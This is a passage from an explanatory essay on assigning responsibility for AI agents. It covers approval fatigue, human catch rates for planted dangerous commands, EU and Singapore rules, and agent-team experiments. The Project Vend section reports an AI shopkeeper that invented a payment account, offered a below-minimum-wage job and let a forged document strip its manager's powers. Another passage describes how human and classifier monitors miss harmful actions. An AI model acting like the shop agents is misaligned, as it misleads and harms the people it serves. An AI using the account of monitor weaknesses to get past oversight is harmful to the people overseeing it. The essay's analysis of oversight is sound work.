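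That may be right for a bank. But if the pump maker's vendor updates its model every month, the buyers would spend much of the year ordering by hand. A less disruptive response, based on Shajari's approach, would be to cut the agent's limit from €10,000 to perhaps €1,000 until it has repeated the 200 orders.

Both remedies require the firm to know about the change. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that cloud models may change without notice even when they have version numbers. It advises engineers to fix the version where they can, record it with every decision, and replay a set of past cases at each update. Akhtyamov, whose gate does not address changes by the vendor, suggests sending the model the same test questions at regular intervals. If its answers to twenty standard orders shift overnight by more than their usual variation,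 something has probably changed, even if the version number is the same.

The vendor changes the model, but whether it also decides to let the new model buy seals depends on what it tells its customers. If it announces the change and keeps the old version available, the pump maker decides when to switch and should answer for switching without a test. If it announces the change but withdraws the old version, the pump maker has less choice, though it can still lower the agent's limit or turn the agent off.

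If the vendor doesn't tell the pump maker about a change, most of the blame for a resulting error seems to belong to the vendor, because the pump maker lacked the information it needed to do its part. The pump maker would still have to explain why it signed a contract that allowed undisclosed changes and why nobody was running the twenty test orders. Who must pay for the damage is a separate question, and EU product law has its own rules about what a product learns after its sale.

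## When a person's approval counts

Orders above €10,000 at the pump maker need approval from the head of purchasing. Suppose an order for seals arrives late on a Friday behind 60 other requests, and the screen shows only a supplier, a part number and a price. The head of purchasing clicks "approve". The firm can now show that a person approved the order, but the head of purchasing would also have approved it if the seals had been the wrong rubber.

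A person can approve an action without having "meaningful human control" over it, a term that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the term into a philosophical account with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the view that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and helps cause the result, but controls very little.

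### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. Whether it does depends on how it would act if the situation were different. For example, an agent that meets the condition orders heat-resistant rubber when there is a good reason to, and would be free to order something cheaper if that reason disappeared.

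A system can get good results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The purchasing agent may have looked just as reliable before July if few of its rush orders involved a change of material. The firm could have checked by replaying a past order with one fact changed, such as steam in the pump instead of cold water. If the agent still chose the same seal, it was not tracking the engineers' reason for the rule.

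Tracking does not require the reasons to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is culpable because of that control.

Some reasons also apply to a series of acts but not to any single act in it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research-group leader whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the leader is committed to supervising students. A leader who approved the refusals one at a time could easily miss this pattern.

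The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

At least one person must have both halves of this understanding. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The pump maker could fail the condition in the same way, even if everyone involved is conscientious. The platform's engineers know that an agent can save its own shortcuts, but they regard seals as the customer's concern. The head of purchasing accepts responsibility for the seals but believes that the agent always asks the engineers.

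A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is for a crash they cause while unfit to make any decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. A pilot should find out before the flight whether the system will let them do their duty, and its designers should make that possible. By the same reasoning, the head of purchasing may be responsible for accepting an approval process that nobody could carry out properly, even if Friday's click was excusable.

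*Meaningful human control* (2021) points out that both conditions are high-level requirements. They do not specify what an engineer should build, but they imply at least four practical needs for someone who has to approve an agent's work.

| Need | Why it matters | What went wrong on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People cannot apply a reason to facts they cannot see | The screen left out the material and the saved notes behind the choice |
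| Time | Checking takes longer than clicking | There were 60 requests in the queue |
| Competence | The person has to understand both the agent and the goods | Nobody had explained that the agent can save its own procedures |
| Power to stop | A refusal must change what happens | A refusal would have halted production, and the managing director had complained about the last one |

When an agent adapts, it is harder for an approver to get the information they need. The pump maker's agent saved its three notes without asking permission, because the approval software treated only orders as actions. An approver needs to see which notes the agent relied on and which of those were added since anyone last checked the notes.

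### Approving, supervising and setting rules

People can oversee an agent in three main ways, and each asks something different of them.

- They can approve each act before it happens, as the head of purchasing does with large orders. This can stop a bad act completely, but the agent has to wait.
- They can supervise while the agent works and interrupt when something looks wrong. The agent keeps its speed, but someone has to be watching and has to notice in time.
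- They can set rules in advance, let the agent work within them, and examine the results afterwards. This takes the least attention during the work and the most thought before it.

Systems for scientific research often give people less than any of these. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, sorted 19 such systems by the main point at which a scientist can respond. In seven systems, scientists respond mainly to the finished output, in four at the end of a phase, and in four to the research plan. Only four were built mainly to let scientists steer or interrupt the work as it happens. For the laboratory agent, a review of the finished output would come only after six weeks of experiments.

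Baum and colleagues argue that agents make both approval and supervision difficult. Checking every act removes the autonomy that makes an agent useful, but someone who looks only for overall patterns may see harm after it has happened. They propose that the person in charge first write a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must ask. The person then reads the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda. For example, after the first week that goes badly, the person might add a line about students to the AI secretary's agenda.

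This is a philosophical proposal, and nobody has yet shown that busy managers would keep using it. Baum and colleagues list four ways it can fail. The person may write a poor agenda, the software may not turn it into a form the agent can use, the agent may not follow it, or the record may go unread. They intend the proposal to complement approval, since the agenda specifies when a person must step in.

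### What people do when an agent asks

The best usage data come from software development. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic examined millions of interactions through its public API and its coding agent, Claude Code. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

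That would mean users still oversee the agent, but by supervising it instead of approving each action. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

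Later figures reflect worse on human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether they review carefully, because if 2% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

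To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

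Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

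Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the outcome. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and developers may take more care with their own projects. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The comparison of real sessions is weaker still, since people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Even so, the catch rate for a blatantly dangerous command was only 13.6%, and the true rate could be several times higher and still be poor.

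People looked more closely when they were asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of this gap must come from people rejecting plans as a matter of taste, but a plan also shows what the agent intends to do overall, which a single command doesn't.

Asking constantly may harm the agent's work as well. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini ten research tasks. It scored 0.39 when it could not ask the user anything, 0.36 when they encouraged it to ask, and 0.24 when it had to ask before every action. Each time it asked, it received an automatic message to continue, so the experiment measured the effect of interruptions without the benefit of a useful answer. The encouraged agent asked only one question in all ten tasks, which suggests that a firm can't rely on such an agent to decide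 when it needs help.

### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose the pump maker's agent sends one buyer 400 requests a day and the buyer spends 30 seconds on each. That takes

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes

or three hours and 20 minutes of uninterrupted checking. Thirty seconds is enough to compare a price with a limit, but not to find out whether a seal can withstand steam.

Suppose that 2% of the requests contain a mistake, which makes 40 mistakes in a five-day week. If the buyer catches 5% of them, roughly what Anthropic's testers managed late in a session, the firm avoids two mistakes a week. If the buyer instead checked only 100 randomly chosen requests a day, those would contain 10 mistakes a week, and a less tired buyer who caught 20% of them would also stop two. In this example, checking the other 300 requests takes two and a half hours a day and prevents no additional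 mistakes.

A reviewer who checks N requests catches N × p × d mistakes, where p is the share of requests that are wrong and d is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. If N doubles and d halves, the reviewer does more work to catch the same number of mistakes, and if d falls further, the reviewer catches fewer than before. By the escalation formula, if d falls from 20% to 5%, a mistake must also cost four times as much to justify a review of the same price.

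In the same 200 minutes, the buyer could spend four minutes on each of 50 requests. If slower checking caught 60% of mistakes, the buyer would catch three a week even if the 50 were chosen at random. If the firm could pick out the 50 requests most likely to go wrong, such as new suppliers and changes of material, and these contained half of all the mistakes, the buyer would catch 12. These catch rates are assumptions, but a firm could measure its own by planting a few faulty orders in the queue, as Anthropic did with commands, and making sure that none reaches a supplier if approved.

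### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Policies often permit a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, but people are bad at this, accepting wrong recommendations and overriding right ones. The condition therefore protects hardly anyone. It also makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from the institution that chose it to the employee who operates it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

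Anthropic's experiment fits this objection well. A company could have cited all 1,053 testers as its human safeguard, but 910 of them would have let the dangerous command through.

Baum and colleagues accept that their own proposal carries a similar risk, because a company can write agendas and hold inspections as "oversight theatre" without changing what the agent does. They reply that their approach at least lets an outsider detect the pretence by comparing the written reasons with the agent's whole record, and that the person in charge still owes those affected an answer, however complete the paperwork. They also say that the person in charge should not yet deploy a system that nobody can genuinely oversee, which concedes most of what Green asks for.

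Another option is to have software do the checking. In a survey of 370 executives by Elsayed and Jones, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical. Software doesn't get tired, but it also misses things. Even after improvements, Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Somebody also has to decide what the software should block, and Green's demand for evidence applies to that choice too.

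Human approval is meant to catch errors, but a signature also identifies someone who must answer for the decision. If the signatory had no realistic chance of noticing the problem, though, the signature creates a moral crumple zone. Green's objection is strongest against hurried approval of hundreds of small acts. It is much weaker when a firm asks reviewers for only a few decisions, gives them enough time and measures how many planted mistakes they find.

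### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk systems only, the EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider (the developer) and the deployer. These systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. If the pump maker used an agent to screen applicants for its purchasing department, that agent would count as high-risk.

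Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
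- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Making an agent stop safely may require extra design work. If the laboratory agent were subject to these rules, a button that stopped the agent but left the furnace heating would not be enough. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

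According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Employers must tell affected workers before introducing such a system at work.

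Of the four needs, these articles cover information, competence and the power to stop well, but neither mentions time. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 400 requests a day lacks the "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that rate, but the Act sets no maximum workload and no minimum catch rate. It also calls for providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, and that help is easier to document than a reduction in the bias itself.

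The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They now apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI that is part of certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation also softened a separate duty that already covers the pump maker. Firms that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

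Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption will be hard to apply to agents that adapt. Suppose a recruitment agent goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps learning from each round of hiring. Replacing its underlying model might well count as a significant design change, while adding a thousand saved notes about which applicants managers preferred might not, even if the notes changed its recommendations more.

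## Assigning responsibility inside organisations and teams of agents

The EU AI Act requires companies that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but it lets each company decide how to divide the work. At the pump maker, the head of purchasing might assume that the IT department reads the agent's memory, while the IT department assumes that purchasing checks the notes about suppliers. The company would still have to answer for the faulty seals, but no employee would have known that preventing them was their job.

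A company can name someone for each of five jobs: owning the agent and answering for its results, setting its limits, monitoring it, checking that the monitoring works, and shutting it down. This settles in advance who has to explain what, though it doesn't remove the problem of many hands.

### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides up most of these jobs. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and not to the systems that others build on them. The pump maker therefore has no duties under the chapter but can borrow its structure. Commitment 8, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets out four responsibilities, with examples of who might hold them. The last column below gives an invented equivalent for the pump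 maker.

| Responsibility | At a model developer | At the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervise how the company manages risk | A risk or audit committee of the board, or an independent council | One non-executive director |
| Ownership: manage the risks of one's own work | The head of research or of product, and managers under them | The head of purchasing |
| Support and monitoring: assess the risks and watch how the owners handle them | A chief risk officer | The finance director, with an analyst who reads the agent's memory |
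| Assurance: tell the board whether all this is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | An outside accountant, twice a year |

The most useful rule in Commitment 8 is that the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. With a purchasing agent, the head of purchasing gets credit for the money it saves, and so has a reason to think a note about skipping second quotes is harmless. The finance director also likes savings, but doesn't have to defend the decision to buy the agent.

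A small company may have too few managers to keep these jobs apart. The code lets smaller developers give oversight to one board member and replace separate assurance with a periodic assessment by the board. They still need an executive for support and monitoring, though the code doesn't repeat the rule that this person must stay out of product work.

Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. Whoever holds a responsibility must get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. An analyst who can't open the agent's memory, or has only an hour a month to read it, can't carry out the responsibility. Signs of a healthy culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take safety information to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*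 (2026) concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for developers.

The four descriptions don't specify who may raise an agent's limits or switch it off. The pump maker could let either the head of purchasing or the finance director lower the limits alone but require both to raise them. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose that an agent gain autonomy in stages as it proves reliable, from giving advice to working alone within audited limits. They illustrate this with an email agent and have not tested it in a company. Somebody still has to judge when the agent has proved reliable, and its owner is the person most likely to do so too early.

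Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. If a buyer stops it for no good reason, the firm orders by hand for a day, which usually costs much less than letting a faulty agent run all weekend because the only person with the password is on holiday. So every buyer could be allowed to stop the agent, while restarting it would need both the head of purchasing and the analyst.

### Singapore's framework for deployers

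Companies that use agents get more direct advice from Singapore. The government launched its framework at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the country's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority or IMDA, revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance, not law. It starts from the position that deployers remain accountable for what their agents decide and do, and suggests how to divide the work among four groups:

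- Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data and the procedures for escalation.
- Product teams design the agent, test it, monitor it and teach people to use it.
- Security teams set basic protections and attack the system themselves to find weaknesses.
- Users follow the company's policies, attend training and report problems.

This division follows the kind of work people do, whereas the EU code also addresses whether roles are independent of each other. In IMDA's example, the product team monitors the agent it built, and none of the four groups has the job of checking the others. IMDA recommends auditing human approvals, for instance by tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond, but its list doesn't assign that audit to anyone. The pump maker could use IMDA's list of tasks and add the EU code's separation between owner and monitor.

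In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the application maintains it and watches for changes to the underlying model. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Nobody at the pump maker is responsible for watching for model changes, so a vendor's update could reach its agent unnoticed.

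Responsibility is harder to divide when an outside supplier is involved. IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask for features such as a log of the agent's tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a vendor can't provide these features, the customer should consider another product or limit the agent's access. Under new guidelines from Singapore's central bank, banks and insurers are accountable for the AI in their services even when a third party developed or operates it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

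### When responsibility can move with the work

Hydari and Muzaffar, who see a firm's evidence and sign-off as often staying behind when the task moves, developed this idea into a theory in May 2026. They call the things that let a company defend a decision afterwards "accountability assets". These include evidence, review procedures, escalation routes and the right to sign off. Whether a company can safely hand such assets to an outside service depends on two things:

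- Verification cost is what it costs to establish that an output is correct, complete and defensible. Checking an invoice number takes seconds, but checking an audit conclusion takes an expert and a file of evidence.
- Responsibility transferability is how far a contract, a warranty or professional rules let someone else stand behind the output. A lawyer can buy a search for past cases but remains responsible for the brief that goes to court.

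Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to buy a task as a component when checking it is cheap and responsibility for it can be transferred. If either condition fails, they expect companies to keep the evidence, review and sign-off under their own control, even when outside software does some of the computing. Certification, insurance or a warranty can make it reasonable to outsource a task the company would otherwise keep.

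Many jobs contain both kinds of task, and purchasing is one of their examples. A risk score for a supplier combines data on sanctions, finances and late deliveries. The customer can check the score against those data, and the vendor can guarantee its service. But approving the supplier is a commitment that named people have to defend. The pump maker's agent was supposed to record how suppliers performed, which resembles scoring, but by saving "use Keller for seals" it effectively approved a change of supplier.

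Hydari and Muzaffar argue that rule debt builds up fastest when a company treats an approval as a score. Somebody has to find the rules later, scattered through prompts and notes, test them and compare them with official policy. They propose that every instruction on how an agent should approve, rank or escalate have an owner, a version history and a test record. One person could do this for the pump maker's agent in an afternoon, but a company with hundreds of agents would need a register.

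Hydari and Muzaffar say that their examples illustrate this theory but don't test it. They suggest that researchers could test it by timing how long experts take to verify an output, reading contracts to see who compensates whom, and counting the decisions that agents make under rules with no owner. Researchers could then see whether companies keep more control where checking is expensive, and whether a new certification scheme or court ruling changes what companies are willing to hand over. The prediction about rule debt is probably the easiest to refute, since companies that outsource approvals should end up with more rules with no owner than companies that outsource only scores. The prediction about control is harder to test because a company can use a lot of outside computing and still count as having kept its "accountability boundary". Researchers would need to agree beforehand on what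 counts as giving it up.

### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Agents can also leave a job undone because each is responsible for a different one. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents could accomplish more than single agents while behaving less well (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

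In their main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, which made it impossible to meet both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, and even with no false alarms the average cost would be

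(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The budget allows only 14 treatments, enough for half the sepsis patients at best. The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a separate coding agent. The coding agents could not talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

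Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. One team had a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, whoever had written it. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows the gain in the share of sepsis cases caught under each arrangement, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team and adjusted for the model. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after also adjusting for whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

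| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have worked by making sure that someone ran the whole program and acted on the result. The specification hardly affected whether anyone did this, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious within their own parts. Only the lead and the specification together worked reliably across the models. The lead alone had uneven results on two models, and the specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently.

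A group chat partly helped the two most capable models but did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. A company that puts "safety is everyone's job" in every agent's instructions may therefore get much less safety than one that gives the job to a single agent with the power to fix things.

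On a second task, recommending news articles, the team's safety score fell by only 3 points with Mythos Preview but by 12 to 17 with the other models, so the model with the largest gap on sepsis had the smallest gap here. A company can't predict how its own team will behave from tests of a single agent or of a team on another job. Combining the safety lead and specification again worked best, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. On consulting proposals, which a language model graded for ethics, an independent ethics lead raised the scores of teams running Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

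The experiments used only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The experiments treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might weigh costs and lives differently. The analysis in the table shows a correlation between checking and safety but doesn't establish that one caused the other. The language model that searched the transcripts for signs of diffusion had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for every finding.

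The coders' behaviour was partly good, since PocketOS would have been better off if its agent had stuck to its task. A safety lead that can change any file has the kind of broad access that makes such accidents possible, so it should have that access in a test environment but not in the live system. If the pump maker used separate agents to find suppliers, compare prices and place orders, it could have a fourth check that the chosen part suits the pump. The fourth agent should be able to hold an order but not place one.

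### A shop with an AI manager

In early 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs ran Project Vend, which put a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent called Claudius in charge of a real business, a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* recounts that Claudius was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and set prices. *Anthropic concludes Project Vend after shopkeeping AI's operational failures*, from particlenews.pages.dev, reports that over a month Claudius mispriced goods, invented a payment account and lost money on tungsten cubes, and the shop's net value fell.

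For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. Anthropic says it wanted to put Claudius under more pressure to perform, and that Cash had a tool for setting targets. Claudius also got newer models, software for tracking customers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Another agent made merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to the chart captions in newsmode's *Project Vend*.

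Sales remained modest. One snapshot in *Project Vend*, a news summary, shows revenue of $408.75 in a day and $2,649.20 so far that quarter, about 18% of the $15,000 quarterly target.

It is doubtful that the manager, Cash, contributed much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash struggled to exert authority. According to newsmode, procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from the manager. That is plausible, because requiring customers to pay first protects the shop however persuasive they are. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and staff over the same period, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

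Cash's authority was also easy to undermine. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev, Claudius mistook a vote on the manager's name for an election to the post and nearly replaced Cash with an Anthropic employee before people stepped in. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the system, someone forged a document showing that the board had suspended Cash's approval powers. Cash eventually accepted it, and everything in the shop was free.

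### Whether an agent can hold a role

Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead had a task, the relevant information and the power to act, which is all an agent needs to do a job. But accountability in Bovens's sense also involves facing consequences from a forum, and it is as doubtful that a safety lead can do this as that the purchasing agent can. The role gave the agent work, but if the agent missed a dangerous fault, the person who set up the team would still have to explain the failure.

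A manager agent could be a useful internal control, but it needs a secure position to act as a forum. Cash could question Claudius, turn down its requests and, in principle, take away its right to give discounts. However, Cash lost its position to a forged document. A manager agent may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. This could easily happen in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, where every agent ran on the same model.

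Each agent's role needs a named person who is responsible for it. At the pump maker, the entry for the agent that checks parts could read: "This agent puts orders for unsuitable parts on hold. The chief engineer sets its rules and answers for what it misses." The chief engineer's name should stay in the entry even if the firm later adds a manager agent between the engineer and the checking agent. When the agents belong to different companies, no single employer can name one person to answer for them all. A laboratory also has to divide responsibility for scientific claims as well as for actions.

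### Outside auditors and voluntary promises

A company that assigns all these roles itself may still judge itself too leniently. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that President Trump and the companies signed in September.

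Voluntary commitments have advantages. Companies can start within weeks, while a law may take years and describe technology that has since changed. Auditors can learn which checks are practical before anyone makes them compulsory. A public promise with a date also makes failure visible, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

The main argument against relying on these promises is that a company can break one, or keep it badly, without legal penalty. If careful testing delays a product while a competitor releases one, the company has a strong reason to test less. The auditors also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no agreed standard for judging the companies.

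The value of an audit also depends on the auditor's independence. The EU code's glossary, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An auditor that earned half its income from one AI developer would presumably not count as independent of that developer. To improve auditors' competence, Singapore announced an accreditation scheme in October 2026 for firms that test AI, along with a guide to testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

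A voluntary code can be backed by legal duties. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. This keeps much of the flexibility of a voluntary scheme, but companies can't avoid their legal duties by refusing to sign. Singapore has relied on guidance for agents but is now considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

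The case for voluntary commitments is therefore strongest when they are a trial run for enforceable rules. Until such rules exist, an audit makes a company accountable only if the report goes to someone who can question the company and act on the answers. A customer also learns little about its own agent's memory and limits from an audit of the model developer. If the pump maker wants an outsider to examine those, it has to hire one itself, and the report should go to the non-executive director as well as the head of purchasing.

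## Records that trace an act to a person

An outside auditor at the pump maker would probably start with July's faulty seals. The order log contains a date, a supplier, a part number, a price and the name of the buyer who marked the order as urgent. The auditor can tell what the agent bought, but not why it bought the wrong rubber.

To hold anyone to account for the order, the auditor needs answers to six questions.

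| Question | What the record of the July order should contain |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the task? | The head of purchasing's grant of authority, with its terms, and the buyer's request |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's identifier and the versions of its model and harness |
| What did it remember and see? | The three notes it retrieved, with their dates and sources, and the catalogue page it read |
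| Which limits applied? | The €10,000 limit and the rules on quotes and materials, as they stood that day |
| What did it do? | Every tool call in order, with no message to the engineers among them |
| Who approved or overrode it? | Nobody, and the rule under which it needed no approval |

*Auditable Agents* (2026) expresses the result of a sound audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the act, c is the circumstances, ν is the finding that the act complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the component or chain responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from tampering. If a required field is missing, the audit can't reach a finding either way. Suppose the pump maker kept only the current text of its rule on materials, and someone reworded it in August. The auditor could not tell whether the July order broke the rule.

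### Why a log of outputs is not enough

A log of requests and outputs may be enough for a fixed agent, because the auditor can resend an old request and expect much the same result. But such a log would omit the purchasing agent's three notes, which appear in neither the requests nor the orders.

An auditor in October can't rely on the agent's current memory to show which notes it used in July, because the agent may have since merged them into a summary or deleted them. Even a complete copy of July's memory would leave some doubt, because an agent with 500 notes may retrieve only five for a given task.

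Some systems also give a memory less weight as it ages. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a system for long-running agents in which confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default:

cₜ = c₀ × 2^(−t/30)

A fact saved with a confidence of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. The system calculates the reduced figure when the agent reads the fact and never changes the stored one. An auditor who finds 0.8 in the file has to work out what figure the agent saw.

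### Tying an agent to a person or firm

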